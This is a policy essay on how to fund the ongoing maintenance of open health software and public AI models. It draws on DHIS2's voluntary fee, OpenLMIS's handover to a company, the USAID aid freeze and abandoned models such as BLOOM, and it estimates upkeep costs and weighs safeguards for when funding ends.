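DHIS2 has had unusually strong support. By the HISP Centre's count, its partners have put almost $130 million into the platform since 2010. The longest-standing partner is Norway's aid agency, Norad, which has supported the Oslo group since 1994 and promised about $10 million more for 2024 to 2028, according to DHIS2's *Norad and HISP continue decades-long collaboration with new 5-year agreement* (2024). That is roughly $2 million a year, which also has to cover work on strengthening health systems.

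The US HIV programme PEPFAR and the Global Fund, which finances work on AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, joined Norway in funding DHIS2 in 2013. UNICEF, the Gates Foundation and the vaccine alliance Gavi followed. In DHIS2's *Our Partners*, the Oslo team argues that sharing the cost reduces the risk, because no donor has to fund the core alone and if one falls short, the others can make up the difference.

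But each donor has its own priorities. In 2022 the health organisation Resolve to Save Lives paid to make DHIS2 easier to use, in support of its hypertension programmes. In November 2023 the HISP Centre announced £14.5 million from the Wellcome Trust for work on climate and health. Such work can benefit everybody, and Wellcome also funds the core. The centre still lacks core funding for tracking medicine stocks at remote clinics, although medicines and supplies take up a large share of health budgets.

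Having many donors helps when one of them changes its mind, but not when they all cut back together. The centre's funding began to fall in late 2024, before the US aid cuts, and the centre reduced its core staff by 15%. Owners of digital public goods have similar worries, and in an open letter on a Digital Public Goods Alliance site they ask for money to maintain what they have built.

Donors that used to fund the core have also shifted their focus to systems in individual countries (DHIS2, 2026). They have a good reason, since ministries should control the systems they depend on. At a meeting in Oslo in September 2025, donors backed a gradual move to funding by countries and called for support for the core in the meantime, but DHIS2 (2025) gives no new sums.

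This shift brings back free riding. A donor that pays Oslo directly covers upkeep for all 76 countries that use DHIS2 nationally. If the donor divides the same money among 76 ministries, each ministry has to decide whether to send some of it to Oslo, knowing that it will get the next version either way.

### What DHIS2's new fee could raise

On 20 May 2026 the HISP Centre launched the Shared Services Fee, a voluntary yearly payment for each production instance, meaning each installation in real use. The software stays free for everyone, including organisations that don't pay. DHIS2 recommends these amounts, in US dollars:

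| Payer | Low-income country | Lower-middle | Upper-middle | High-income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public body | 5,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 30,000 |
| Private company | 10,000 | 20,000 | 35,000 | 50,000 |
| Non-governmental organisation | 7,500 | 7,500 | 7,500 | 7,500 |

A ministry with separate systems for health statistics, medicine stocks and disease surveillance would owe three fees. If a lower-middle-income ministry merged five systems into two, its bill would drop from $50,000 to $20,000. Charging per system rewards ministries for simpler arrangements, which are also easier to patch, but Oslo's income would fall as ministries merged their systems.

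The centre wants the fee and its other paid services to cover 25% of the cost of developing the core by 2027. As an illustration, we can use past investment as a guide to that cost. Spread over 15 years, $130 million is about $8.7 million a year, and a quarter of that is about $2.2 million. Split equally, each country's share would be about $29,000 if all 76 paid, or about $87,000 if only 25 did.

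The recommended fees, between $5,000 and $20,000 per instance, are lower than that. If all 76 countries paid for one instance each, the centre would raise between $0.4 million and $1.5 million. At $10,000 per instance, it would need about 220 paying instances to reach $2.2 million, or nearly three per country. If 25 countries paid, each would have to pay for nearly nine.

The real target may be higher, since a 15-year average probably understates today's costs. According to the HISP Centre's *HISP Strategy*, partners contributed more than $21 million for 2022, although that money also covered installing and using DHIS2.

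Companies could fill some of the gap. In April, DHIS2 (2026) announced a partnership programme for makers of connected software, with nine founding partners. DHIS2 lists the top tier at $50,000 to $100,000 a year, so nine partners paying the maximum would add $900,000 a year. The actual sum is probably much smaller, because other digital public goods can join a lower tier free and firms that also install DHIS2 get half off.

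Richer countries are another possible source of money. More of them now use DHIS2, particularly for disease surveillance, but they have given the core little money. Their suppliers mostly work outside the HISP network, and their purchasing rules rarely allow contributions to free software. They can pay the fee because it is invoiced. If ten high-income governments each paid for one instance, that would bring in $300,000, as much as 60 low-income governments would.

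The centre developed the fee in discussion with the Global Fund and Gavi, so that countries could include it in grant budgets. At $10,000 a year each, 76 countries would pay about $2.3 million over three years. Devex, a news site on international development, reports that the Global Fund is allocating $10.78 billion to countries for 2026 to 2028, so the fees would take about 0.02% of that. But the allocation is down from the $13.1 billion first allocated for the previous three years, and a ministry that pays the fee has to cut other spending. If the Global Fund required the fee in every grant that relies on DHIS2, no ministry with such a grant could leave the others to pay for upkeep.

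Organisations that pay become Contributing Partners. They take part in workshops before the team sets its yearly priorities, attend a strategy forum and receive an annual report on how the centre spent the money. The centre can't restrict the software to partners, so it offers them influence. This may attract a ministry that badly wants a particular feature, though each partner's influence will shrink as more join. A ministry that can't afford the fee still gets every patch but may have less say in what the centre builds next.

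There seem to be no published results yet on who has paid or how much. The centre calls the fee an experiment and expects to adjust it.

### OpenEMR's appeal and OpenLMIS's fees

OpenEMR had trouble raising a much smaller sum for work that clearly benefited its users. The OpenEMR Foundation's *Join Us in Funding OpenEMR's 2025 Certification* (2025) asked for $200,000 by the end of the year to cover fees and about 2,000 hours of work to meet updated US certification rules. American practices need certified software to take part in some federal programmes. The foundation says thousands of practices use OpenEMR, and $50 each from 4,000 of them would have met the target.

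A user in the forum thread for the OpenEMR Foundation's appeal, *Support • Empower • Innovate*, noticed that it had raised only 22% of its goal, or about $44,000. The reply was that certification was on track anyway, thanks to a "massive effort" by the developers, and that donations would help to compensate them fairly. This was honest, but users also learned from it that the work would get done whether or not they paid. The work was completed, and version 8.0 is certified.

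In *Shaping the market for digital health tools*, Owen, Fourie and colleagues (2025) found that 56% of the open health tools they track named grants as part of their business model. They wrote this roadmap for Digital Square, an initiative that has channelled $31 million from donors to such tools. They also report that governments and donors sometimes assume free software has no running costs. Their main financial recommendation is to blend several sources of funding, with donors paying early on and investors, private customers and government budgets covering more of the cost later.

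Two examples suggest that funding upkeep works best when the payer gets most of the benefit. India's government funds Nikshay, a tuberculosis platform it developed with the organisation Everwell. More than 14,000 Indian health-care providers use it daily. OpenFn, a tool for moving data between systems, earns money from licences and services, and a foundation invested $2 million in its steward. An investor has much less reason to pay for a security fix that every user gets free.

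OpenLMIS tried to replace grants with fees. Its original steward, the non-profit VillageReach, handed the software to a company, Vitalliance, which cut costs and now covers core maintenance from fees. But Owen and colleagues report that donor-funded non-governmental organisations pay most of those fees, and that direct government funding has been hard to get. DHIS2's fee could have the same weakness. If ministries pay it out of Global Fund grants, Oslo could still depend on a handful of donors even if it sends out 76 invoices.

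### What it would cost to keep a model

Like DHIS2, a public model needs programmers, testers and support staff, but its steward may also have to pay for retraining. The estimate below is for a steward that maintains two models the same sizes as the Apertus models and offers a hosted version. The staffing, prices and testing plan are assumptions, not figures from the Apertus team.

The retraining cost is based on the extra training that produced version 1.5. That training took roughly 10²⁴ operations for both models together, counting six operations per weight per token. If an AI chip does 400 trillion useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent, the update would take about 720,000 chip-hours and cost $1.4 million. The figure in the table is double this, to allow for trial runs and failures.

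| Cost | Assumption | Per year | Equivalent for DHIS2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 12 people at $150,000 each | $1.8 million | Similar |
| Safety testing | Specialists mark 30,000 answers twice a year, and outsiders carry out a $250,000 audit | $0.4 million | Audits, plus tests that programmers can largely automate |
| Hosting | Three servers with eight chips each, running all year | $0.4 million | Ministries mostly pay for their own servers |
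| Retraining | One update the size of Apertus 1.5, with trial runs | $2.9 million | None |
| Total | | $5.5 million | |

The testing estimate is based on 3,000 questions in each of ten languages, with a pharmacist paid $50 an hour taking three minutes to mark each answer. Marking one language would take 150 hours and cost $7,500 per release, which many ministries could afford if they could find the pharmacists.

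Retraining accounts for more than half of the total. Without it, the steward would need about $2.6 million a year. Training both models again from scratch would cost more than $10 million at the same prices, not counting trial runs. The cost of upkeep therefore depends heavily on how a fault has to be fixed. The $2.6 million budget would cover a filter or a short round of fine-tuning, but it might not cover a fix that requires new training data.

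In the earlier example, ten ministries each save $300,000 a year from shared upkeep. If upkeep costs $5.5 million, each would have to pay $550,000, so sharing wouldn't be worthwhile even if all ten joined. At least 19 ministries would have to join before each paid less than it saved. If upkeep costs $2.6 million, nine would be enough.

A university with its own supercomputer may not be billed for most of the cost of retraining a model. The national computing centre might provide the chip-hours free, as donors do for the Public AI Inference Utility. But other researchers then can't use those hours, and the model's next update depends on whoever allocates the machine's time.

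A retrained model may also lose its value within a couple of years, while test questions, cleaned data and dose tables can be reused with the next model. A steward with only $2.6 million a year would probably help the nurses more by maintaining these materials and adapting a good existing model than by retraining its own.

### The programs that run models

The estimate leaves out the software that runs a model, because stewards usually get it free. One of the most widely used is llama.cpp, which runs models on people's own computers and is the basis for Ollama. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (Lee, Li and Widder, 2026) analysed 7,681 code changes that the project accepted between March 2023 and March 2026.

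By then llama.cpp supported 104 families of models, but the organisations that released them had done little of the work. Lee and colleagues looked at the 69 families with at least five accepted changes. The median model owner had contributed nothing to the code for its own models, and owners made only 6.7% of all the changes. The core team made 34.4%, and people whose employers the researchers couldn't identify made 30.2%. Some of those people may have worked for model owners, so the owners' share could be higher. Even so, model owners are free riding on llama.cpp, as ministries do on DHIS2.

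A public steward could do its share of the upkeep cheaply. A family of models typically needed only five changes, while each type of hardware needed 40. Most new releases would therefore probably take a programmer weeks rather than years, although somebody also has to review the changes and fix what breaks later.

Independent programmers made about 65% of the accepted changes to llama.cpp in the project's early quarters, but only about 30% by 2026. Chip makers now contribute more because support for their hardware helps them sell it. The company behind llama.cpp had money from two technology investors but no lasting source of income, and in February 2026 its core team became employees of Hugging Face.

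The move gave the team salaries, and the code is still open. But a public steward may now depend on Hugging Face both to distribute its weights and to employ the people who maintain the program that runs them. If the company lost interest, others could legally continue developing the code, but they would need programmers who understood it. Lee and colleagues recommend sustained public funding for such tools, which would be a sensible precaution and would probably cost little compared with training another model.

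### Who can stop paying and who gains a say

Under each way of funding a model, someone can stop paying and someone has a say in the work, but they are not always the same people. The last column below is partly inference, because few of these arrangements have funded a model's upkeep for long.

| Way to pay | Example | Who can stop paying | Who gains a say |
|---|---|---|---|
| One state | Switzerland for Apertus | One government | That government and users at home |
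| Pooled donors | DHIS2's investors | Each donor, though others may fill the gap | The donors, especially large ones |
| User fees | DHIS2's Shared Services Fee | Each user, every year | Users that can afford to pay |
| Procurement rules | A share of every contract | The government that made the rule, or buyers who choose another model | Buyers and their suppliers |
| Maintenance fund | Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency | The agency, when a contract ends, or the government behind it | The agency, which chooses the projects |
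| A company's payroll | Hugging Face for llama.cpp | The company | The company |

A single state can be a reliable funder if it gets something in return. Norway has supported the Oslo group from its aid budget for more than 30 years. Switzerland has a more direct interest in Apertus, which translates Romansh and handles confidential documents in Ticino. That interest may protect the model's funding, but it also gives the team good reason to put Swiss languages first. Apertus 1.5 got worse at Swahili, and Swiss voters are unlikely to object.

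Pooling funds spreads the risk among several payers. Current AI, a partnership for AI in the public interest, launched in February 2025 with about $400 million from the French government, foundations and companies. At $5.5 million per model per year, that would in theory maintain a dozen models for six years. But the partnership has other aims, such as creating datasets, and new projects are as attractive to its backers as country projects are to the backers of DHIS2.

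Procurement rules reduce free riding by tying the payment to something the buyer wants. Suppose governments sent a public model's steward 2% of every contract for adapting the model. A $500,000 contract would yield $10,000. The community lead for Apertus knew of 70 outside deployments, and one such contract for each would yield $700,000. That would cover a little over a quarter of the smaller budget for one year, and many of the contracts wouldn't recur. A buyer could also avoid the charge by choosing Gemma, so the rule would work better if it applied to every open model the government used.

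Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency is the best-studied fund for maintaining open software. *Measuring the Invisible* (Domenech Burin, 2026) describes contracts that start at €50,000 and last 6 to 24 months, in a portfolio of 187 projects. Under one contract, the developers of curl, a data-transfer tool with more than 20 billion installations, worked through 122 known bugs.

Domenech Burin, who works for the agency, compared 12 code repositories from four of these projects with a control group of 62 that it hadn't funded. With funding, developers made about 144% more changes to the code than the comparison predicted. Funding had no clear effect on the number of contributors, new releases or closed issues. The sample is small and the estimates vary widely, so the exact figure means little. But the pattern suggests that the money paid for more time from people who already knew the code and didn't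 bring in new ones. The agency also has a separate programme that funds individual developers, which may do more to bring in new people.

Contracts of this kind would suit work with a clear end, such as writing Chichewa dosing questions or adding a new release to llama.cpp. They are less suitable for reading nurses' reports, because the reports would keep coming after the contract ended.

The steward could match each cost to the payer most likely to keep paying. Users of the hosted version could pay for the servers. The home state could employ the permanent staff. Donors could jointly fund retraining, which requires a large sum at irregular intervals and gives them a new release to announce.

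Malawi's health ministry could contribute very little under any of these arrangements. Raising $5.5 million would take 1,100 payments of $5,000, the amount DHIS2 asks of public bodies in low-income countries. Funders outside Malawi would therefore pay for almost all the upkeep of the nurses' model, and if influence depended on how much each funder paid, they would also decide which faults to fix first. The steward could reserve places in its planning meetings for ministries that can't pay but whose patients depend on the model's answers.

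## What happens when the funding stops

If funders outside Malawi pay for almost all the upkeep of the nurses' model, they can stop paying for reasons that have nothing to do with Malawi. In January 2025 the US government froze its foreign aid, and it cancelled most of the programmes run by USAID, its aid agency, over the following months. It had been spending $12 billion to $13 billion a year on global health, including some on open software. The freeze gave researchers something close to an experiment, because many projects faced the same shock at once for reasons unrelated to how well they were run.

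When funding stops, anyone can still copy a free program's code, but people may not go on repairing it. *Open Source and Global Health*, part of the documentation for iHRIS, a free system that keeps records of health workers, is right about the code when it argues that free software "can't be lost to funding loss".

### Repairs before and after the aid freeze

Sheng and Finnegan (2026), in *Maintenance dynamics in digital health public goods*, examined whether developers dealt with problems more slowly after the freeze. They chose eight projects from the Digital Public Goods Alliance's registry, all used in clinics or by community health workers and all previously supported by USAID or its partners. DHIS2, OpenEMR and OpenLMIS weren't among them. Each project keeps a public list of issues, which include bugs, requests and proposed changes to the code. They collected 7,922 issues from June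 2023 to June 2025 and counted how many the developers closed each week.

The closure rate here is the number of issues closed per issue-day of backlog, because a project with more open issues has more to close. An issue-day is one issue open for one day, so 100 issues that stay open all week make 700 issue-days. If developers close ten issues in a week when 100 are open, and ten in a later week when 200 are open, their closure rate has halved.

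The main method, an interrupted time series, fits a trend to the weekly figures before 20 January 2025 and extends it past that date to estimate what would have happened without the freeze. The real figures can then differ from the estimate through a sudden jump, a gradual drift or both. Sheng and Finnegan also allowed for the time of year, since developers slow down over holidays, and grouped the projects by how they were funded.

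| Main funding | Projects | Change in closure rate at the freeze | Further change each week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants | OpenMRS, Bahmni, Community Health Toolkit, iHRIS | 26% lower, not statistically significant | 1% higher, not significant |
| Grants and sales | CommCare, E-Heza, OpenSRP | 71% higher | 5% lower |
| Company investment | Google's Open Health Stack | 35% higher, not significant | 10% lower |

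In the group with mixed funding, a weekly decline of 5% would have cancelled the initial jump in issue closures after about ten weeks. By the end of June, developers would have been closing issues at about half the expected rate. The study doesn't establish why closures rose at first. Teams may have hurried to finish work before their contracts ended, or tidied up their issue lists.

Google's project declined most, to roughly an eighth of the expected rate by the end of June. Sheng and Finnegan think this happened because the USAID and World Health Organization staff who had worked with Google on it were no longer available. But this is only one project, and its closure rate had already fallen sharply after mid-2024.

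The projects that relied on grants showed no clear change at the freeze, but the published margin of error runs from a 53% fall to a 16% rise, so the study could have missed a serious slowdown. Some of the effects may also have come after June 2025. For example, OpenMRS planned a release for November 2025, but its *Release Notes 3.6* dates the release to 11 March 2026 and gives no reason for the delay.

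The researchers had no comparison group of similar projects outside the US aid system, and they couldn't confirm how much American money each project was receiving. As a check, they repeated the analysis with three false dates for the freeze. They found few significant changes using April and July 2024, but more than half of the tests using October 2024 showed significant changes. Sheng and Finnegan consider this consistent with the freeze, because the US budget year starts in October. But October came three months before the freeze, so something else was probably already affecting the projects.

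A closed issue also isn't always a fixed one, since developers close duplicates and invalid reports too. The researchers used a small language model to sort issues by severity, and one of their examples of a "critical" bug is the removal of a stray print statement, which seems like routine cleanup. Only 99 issues were classed as severe, too few to show whether dangerous flaws stayed open longer. The study is reasonable evidence that routine upkeep slowed in some projects within months, but it doesn't show which kind of funding is safest.

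### Two surveys with different answers

A ministry would notice a broken system sooner than a slow repair. DHIS2's *Now is the time to invest in locally-owned health data systems* (2025) describes two surveys about these problems from early 2025, which seem to contradict each other. One came from the Health Data Collaborative, a partnership of health agencies, countries and donors, and the other from the HISP Centre.

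| | Health Data Collaborative | HISP Centre |
|---|---|---|
| Who answered | 79 respondents in 37 countries, 90% of them non-governmental | Members of the HISP network |
| Systems covered | Health data systems in general | National systems based on DHIS2 |
| Test of success | "Fully operational" | Still online |
| Result | 33.3% passed, and 69.7% had disrupted data management and reporting | All passed, some with disruptions |

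The two tests explain part of the difference. If a server works but the clerks who enter tuberculosis data have lost their jobs, the system is online but not fully operational. The HISP Centre found that some countries had stopped collecting data for certain programmes because American projects had paid the staff, and that some DHIS2 technical teams that depended entirely on US agencies were on furlough.

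The respondents also saw different systems. Non-governmental organisations often ran systems for projects that the United States funded, and these were among the first to close. PEPFAR's global HIV database, DATIM, went offline almost overnight. The Health Data Collaborative's survey had so few government respondents that it shows little about systems that ministries ran themselves. Its two percentages also fit 33 or 66 answers better than 79, so some respondents probably skipped those questions.

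Kenya shows how both results could be right. In March 2025 its health ministry suddenly lost access to the national electronic medical records system, which is built on OpenMRS. *A Year After USAID* (Powell and Badiee, 2026) reports that the losses of access to health data systems in Kenya and Zambia were temporary. The HISP Centre's survey wouldn't have counted Kenya's loss as a failure because it covered a different system, DHIS2. Anyone could have downloaded OpenMRS while the ministry was locked out, but a new copy wouldn't have contained Kenyan patients' records.

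The HISP Centre had an interest in finding that the systems stayed online, because it was appealing for investment in DHIS2 and the local groups in its network earn money from supporting these systems. The finding is still fairly credible, because those groups know the systems well and a ministry would soon notice if its national system disappeared. The centre's explanation, that local ownership and skills kept the systems running, is plausible but harder to test. Sri Lanka's Family Health Bureau reports that the government fully funds its DHIS2 systems, which supports this explanation.

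Neither survey measured whether the shared software was still being properly maintained. The HISP Centre's 15% cut in core staff came while security threats and requests for better performance kept growing. Losing a programmer in Oslo is more likely to delay a patch or leave a test unrun than to stop a ministry's server, so a survey a few weeks after the aid cuts would miss the effect.

### Two services that many projects shared

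Projects that lost American money had fewer places to look for a replacement. Digital Square, which had channelled donors' money to open health tools, was reaching the planned end of its seven-year main grant from the Gates Foundation. Its executive director, Ekbladh, writes in *Digital health in transition* that its agreement with USAID ended at around the same time. Having two funders therefore gave Digital Square little protection. Ekbladh adds that increased giving by philanthropists hadn't made up for cuts by governments.

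The CVE list, which gives software flaws their public reference numbers, nearly lapsed for a different reason. MITRE, an American non-profit, runs it under a contract with the US government. In a letter leaked on 15 April 2025, MITRE warned that the contract would expire the next day. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, then extended it by 11 months. Members of the list's board announced a foundation to make the list less dependent on one government, and the European Union opened its own database of flaws in May.

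The CVE list was still working in July 2026, when it recorded the database flaw in DHIS2. If it had stopped, the Oslo team could still have written a patch, but administrators and security tools would have found it harder to tell which flaw the patch fixed. CISA had acted within about a day to keep the list running, after an outcry from security specialists around the world who use it constantly. If a model used by nurses in Malawi lost its funding, far fewer influential people would complain.

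### OpenLMIS after the donors

OpenLMIS lost the prospect of long-term donor funding five years before the aid freeze. The project began in 2008, and its funders included the Rockefeller Foundation, the Gates Foundation and USAID. Vota (2020) reports in *What a Cloudy Future of OpenLMIS Means for Open Source Software* that by early 2020 the organisations behind it had concluded they couldn't raise enough money to keep developing it together. This surprised him because USAID had a $9.5 billion programme for health supply chains, the problem OpenLMIS was built to solve.

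The partners considered setting up a new non-profit, finding a company to take over, or releasing the code and ending their support. Under the last option, according to an OpenLMIS planning presentation, existing users would have to maintain the software themselves, with no global support and nobody to look after even the website. The partners chose a company, but Vota doubted that an outside firm would find income where they had failed, and thought they might eventually have to end their support anyway.

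Under a plan announced in March 2021, Vitalliance, a joint venture between the African logistics company Imperial and the American software company One Network, would gradually take over OpenLMIS during the next year, with coaching from the existing team. According to ICTworks' *New OpenLMIS Public-Private Partnership for Open Source Sustainability* (2021), more than 11,000 health facilities in nine African countries were using OpenLMIS, and Vitalliance promised to keep it free and open. In a comment on the announcement, Vota predicted that Vitalliance would do the minimum on the free version and invest in paid extensions.

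Both parent companies have since been bought, Imperial by the Dubai ports group DP World in 2022 and One Network by the software company Blue Yonder in 2024. So a steward that finds a successor may later depend on owners it didn't choose.

Public evidence conflicts on whether anyone still maintains OpenLMIS. Its *Living Product Roadmap* ends in October 2023, but its *Release Notes* list two full versions every year from 2020 to 2024, so the change of steward doesn't seem to have slowed releases. Another came out on 31 March 2025, and the *3.19.0 Release Notes* (2025) describe 125 manual tests that the team ran on each candidate version. A small update followed on 7 April.

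The list of releases still ended there in June 2026, a gap of 14 months and about twice as long as any other since 2017. Work had continued, however. OpenLMIS's *Release Checklist v3.19.2* gives a target date of 28 November 2025 and skips only one of the 12 main services because nobody had changed its code. The checklist doesn't establish that the team released the finished version.

Countries are also still using and adopting OpenLMIS. SolDevelo, a software company on its core team, planned to maintain the Gambian system until the end of 2026. In June 2026 the Democratic Republic of Congo launched an OpenLMIS pilot to track medicines and vaccines, according to fundsforNGOs' *DR Congo Launches Digital System to Track Medicines and Vaccines* (2026).

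OpenLMIS was therefore still maintained in late 2025 and probably still is, but a ministry can't confirm from public records that the software has had a security fix since April 2025. Publishing an up-to-date roadmap would cost almost nothing and remove much of the doubt.

Moving to a company didn't end the reliance on donors either. SolDevelo's *Transforming the health logistics landscape with OpenLMIS* lists USAID and the Gates Foundation among the partners behind its work in 2024, and its work in Angola was part of USAID's supply-chain programme.

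Nigeria has a similar problem. Gavi's *Evaluer l'écosystème OpenLMIS et cerner les facteurs clés favorisant son utilisation efficace* (2025) found the software running in all 835 of the country's vaccine cold stores, but some workers were paying for their own internet data. According to *Enablers and barriers to implementing a digital logistics system*, Gavi, UNICEF and the Clinton Health Access Initiative covered the operating costs, and the government had not committed to covering them long term. If those partners left, Nigeria could lose the use of the system even though its steward was still maintaining it.

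### What would stop for the nurses' model

If the university's grant ended in March and the two engineers who best understand the model left in April, the nurses would notice nothing. The ministry's server would keep answering their questions as quickly and confidently as before, because a model's weights don't wear out.

But nobody at the university would test the model against new treatment guidelines, read reports of wrong doses or train a correction. If Malawi changed its recommended malaria treatment, the model might keep suggesting the old one. The ministry could keep its own dosing table and output filter up to date, which is another reason to keep them separate from the weights. But the ministry couldn't easily replace the engineers' knowledge of how they trained the model.

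Users of a hosted version would find out sooner, because the service would go offline when nobody paid for the servers. Hosting is the best way to deliver a correction, but it also means users lose access more abruptly. A national host with its own budget and copy of the weights could keep running the model after the university's service closed.

If a year passes without new weights, a ministry can't tell whether the next release is late, the model needed no changes, or nobody is working on it. DHIS2 administrators can at least look up whether the Oslo team still supports their version.

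Model files may eventually stop running, because they depend on other software. In August 2023, llama.cpp adopted a new file format, and later versions could not open older files. Owners had to convert their models or stay on an old version of the program, which would get no more security fixes. Converting a popular model is easy because somebody has usually done it already. A ministry with its own modified model would need someone who could convert it and check its answers afterwards.

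### BLOOM and two later models

BLOOM is the best-known early example of an open model that depended on public money. More than 1,000 researchers took part in BigScience, the year-long project that built it, which the company Hugging Face coordinated. French public bodies provided about €3 million worth of time on the Jean Zay supercomputer. The team released the model in July 2022. It has 176 billion weights and was trained on text in 46 languages.

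A ministry in Malawi could have had good reason to choose BLOOM, because Chichewa was one of its training languages. But according to BLOOM's documentation, Chichewa made up only 0.0001% of the training text, which is about 1.6 megabytes, or roughly three novels. Correcting the model's mistakes in Chichewa would probably have required new text and more training.

BigScience was a temporary collaboration, and no permanent institution took on improving BLOOM. BigScience researchers released BLOOMZ, a version fine-tuned to follow instructions, in November 2022. No corrected version of the main model seems to have appeared since. Under BLOOM's licence, users are expected to make reasonable efforts to use the latest version, but this can't help them if nobody makes a new one.

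Other groups have reused parts of the work. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center adapted one of the smaller BLOOM models to Catalan and Spanish in 2023, then trained its own Salamandra models from scratch. Hugging Face still hosts the BLOOM files, though the project has ended. But newer models soon outperformed BLOOM. It scored 39% on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, in results that Bloomberg's researchers published in 2023. The larger Apertus 1.5 model scored 76.5% on the same test, where guessing would score about 25%.

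Funding for Germany's OpenGPT-X ended sooner after its first major release. The economy ministry provided about €14 million from the start of 2022 to the end of March 2025. The project released Teuken-7B, a model trained in all 24 official EU languages, in November 2024, which left only four months of funded work. Fraunhofer IAIS, one of the project's leaders, was also working with AI Sweden on a new family of European models. This kept some of the expertise in use but didn't give Teuken's users a permanent team to fix problems with the model.

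AI Sweden's own model had a somewhat similar history. The organisation developed GPT-SW3 for Swedish and other Nordic languages with partners and some public money. In 2024 it released a version of Meta's Llama 3 that it had trained further on Nordic text. AI Sweden continued to operate and its experience was still useful, but anyone who had fine-tuned GPT-SW3 would have had to repeat that work on the new model to benefit from it.

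Three examples are too few to show how often public models lapse. In these cases, the files and some of the people outlasted the project, while work mostly moved from the original model to newer ones. That is often a sensible use of researchers' time, but it is less useful to a ministry that has spent a year testing the old model and would need money and pharmacists to test another.

### Which safeguards have worked

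There is little systematic evidence on what happens after donors leave. *Program sustainability post PEPFAR direct service support in the Western Cape* cites estimates that at least 40% to 50% of social programmes collapse within a year of losing their funding, and that only about 1% of development projects are evaluated afterwards. Those figures aren't about software, so the evidence for particular safeguards comes mostly from individual cases.

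A reserve is the most obvious protection, but none of these projects seems to offer a good example of a reserve replacing a major grant. Emergency money has worked temporarily for the Demographic and Health Surveys, a widely used programme that USAID had mostly funded. Powell and Badiee report that philanthropists stepped in to keep it running for up to three more years. The maintainers of a little-known model can't count on a similar rescue.

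A steward could more realistically save enough to close down properly. At the upkeep prices used earlier, three people for a year would cost $450,000 and a final round of tests in ten languages $75,000. For about $525,000, a fifth of the smaller annual budget, the team could publish the known faults, warn users and train whoever takes over. Funders would have to let the steward set this money aside solely for closing down, because otherwise the steward would spend it on a new release.

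Having several funders offers some protection, unless they all leave at once, as Digital Square's did. DHIS2 had enough funders to keep going with fewer staff. Stewards could ask for grants with different end dates and look for money outside aid budgets, as the HISP Centre is doing with its Shared Services Fee. *Co-design of the Implementation Toolkit for Small and Sick Newborn Care* describes how the toolkit's makers tried to plan for a loss of funding from the start, giving it two owners, several funders and a web address that doesn't belong to any one institution. It is too early to tell whether this will keep the toolkit going.

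Handing a project to a named successor has the best record, mainly because of OpenLMIS. Its old team spent a year handing over, and new versions came out for at least three years afterwards. By contrast, when OSEHRA closed, VistA's code and issue tracker were split between two organisations. The mSupply Foundation's *The Elixir of Life for Open Source Projects* (2025) warns that programmers need a year or more to learn a large project, and that training a local team and then leaving "will fail". The foundation makes a rival to OpenLMIS and wants donors to keep paying for shared software, but its warning about the time needed is consistent with OpenLMIS's year-long handover.

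An organization that takes over a model needs computing power and people who understand the data to retrain it, so a copy of the files is not enough. Apertus has some protection because three Swiss institutions share the work, and if one left, the others would keep some of the knowledge. But all three depend heavily on Swiss federal funding, so a budget cut could affect them all at once.

Archives have kept OpenLMIS's code, VistA's code and BLOOM's weights available. A group taking over Apertus would also have its data recipes and saved checkpoints. BLOOM would be harder to take over because BigScience released only part of its training text, with conditions on access. Even with a complete archive, somebody has to pay for maintenance, and no new team seems to have corrected an abandoned public model yet.

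Some projects tell users in advance when support will end or shrink. UW DIGI's *Releases* page for OpenELIS, a laboratory system, marks each version as current, past, legacy or deprecated. Keyman (2026), which makes software for typing in many languages, says that if it misses its funding target, it will still fix bugs as best it can but will release new versions less often and with fewer features. Such notices give a ministry a reason to ask for money before an emergency, though they don't make people upgrade, as DHIS2's experience with old versions shows.

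An end date would be especially useful for a model because the steward can set one while it still has staff. The university could state that it will support the nurses' model until 31 December 2028, and extend the date whenever it secures another year of funding. The ministry's software could read that date and warn administrators six months ahead. If the date passed without an extension, the software could stop answering dosing questions, even if nobody was left at the university to warn the nurses.
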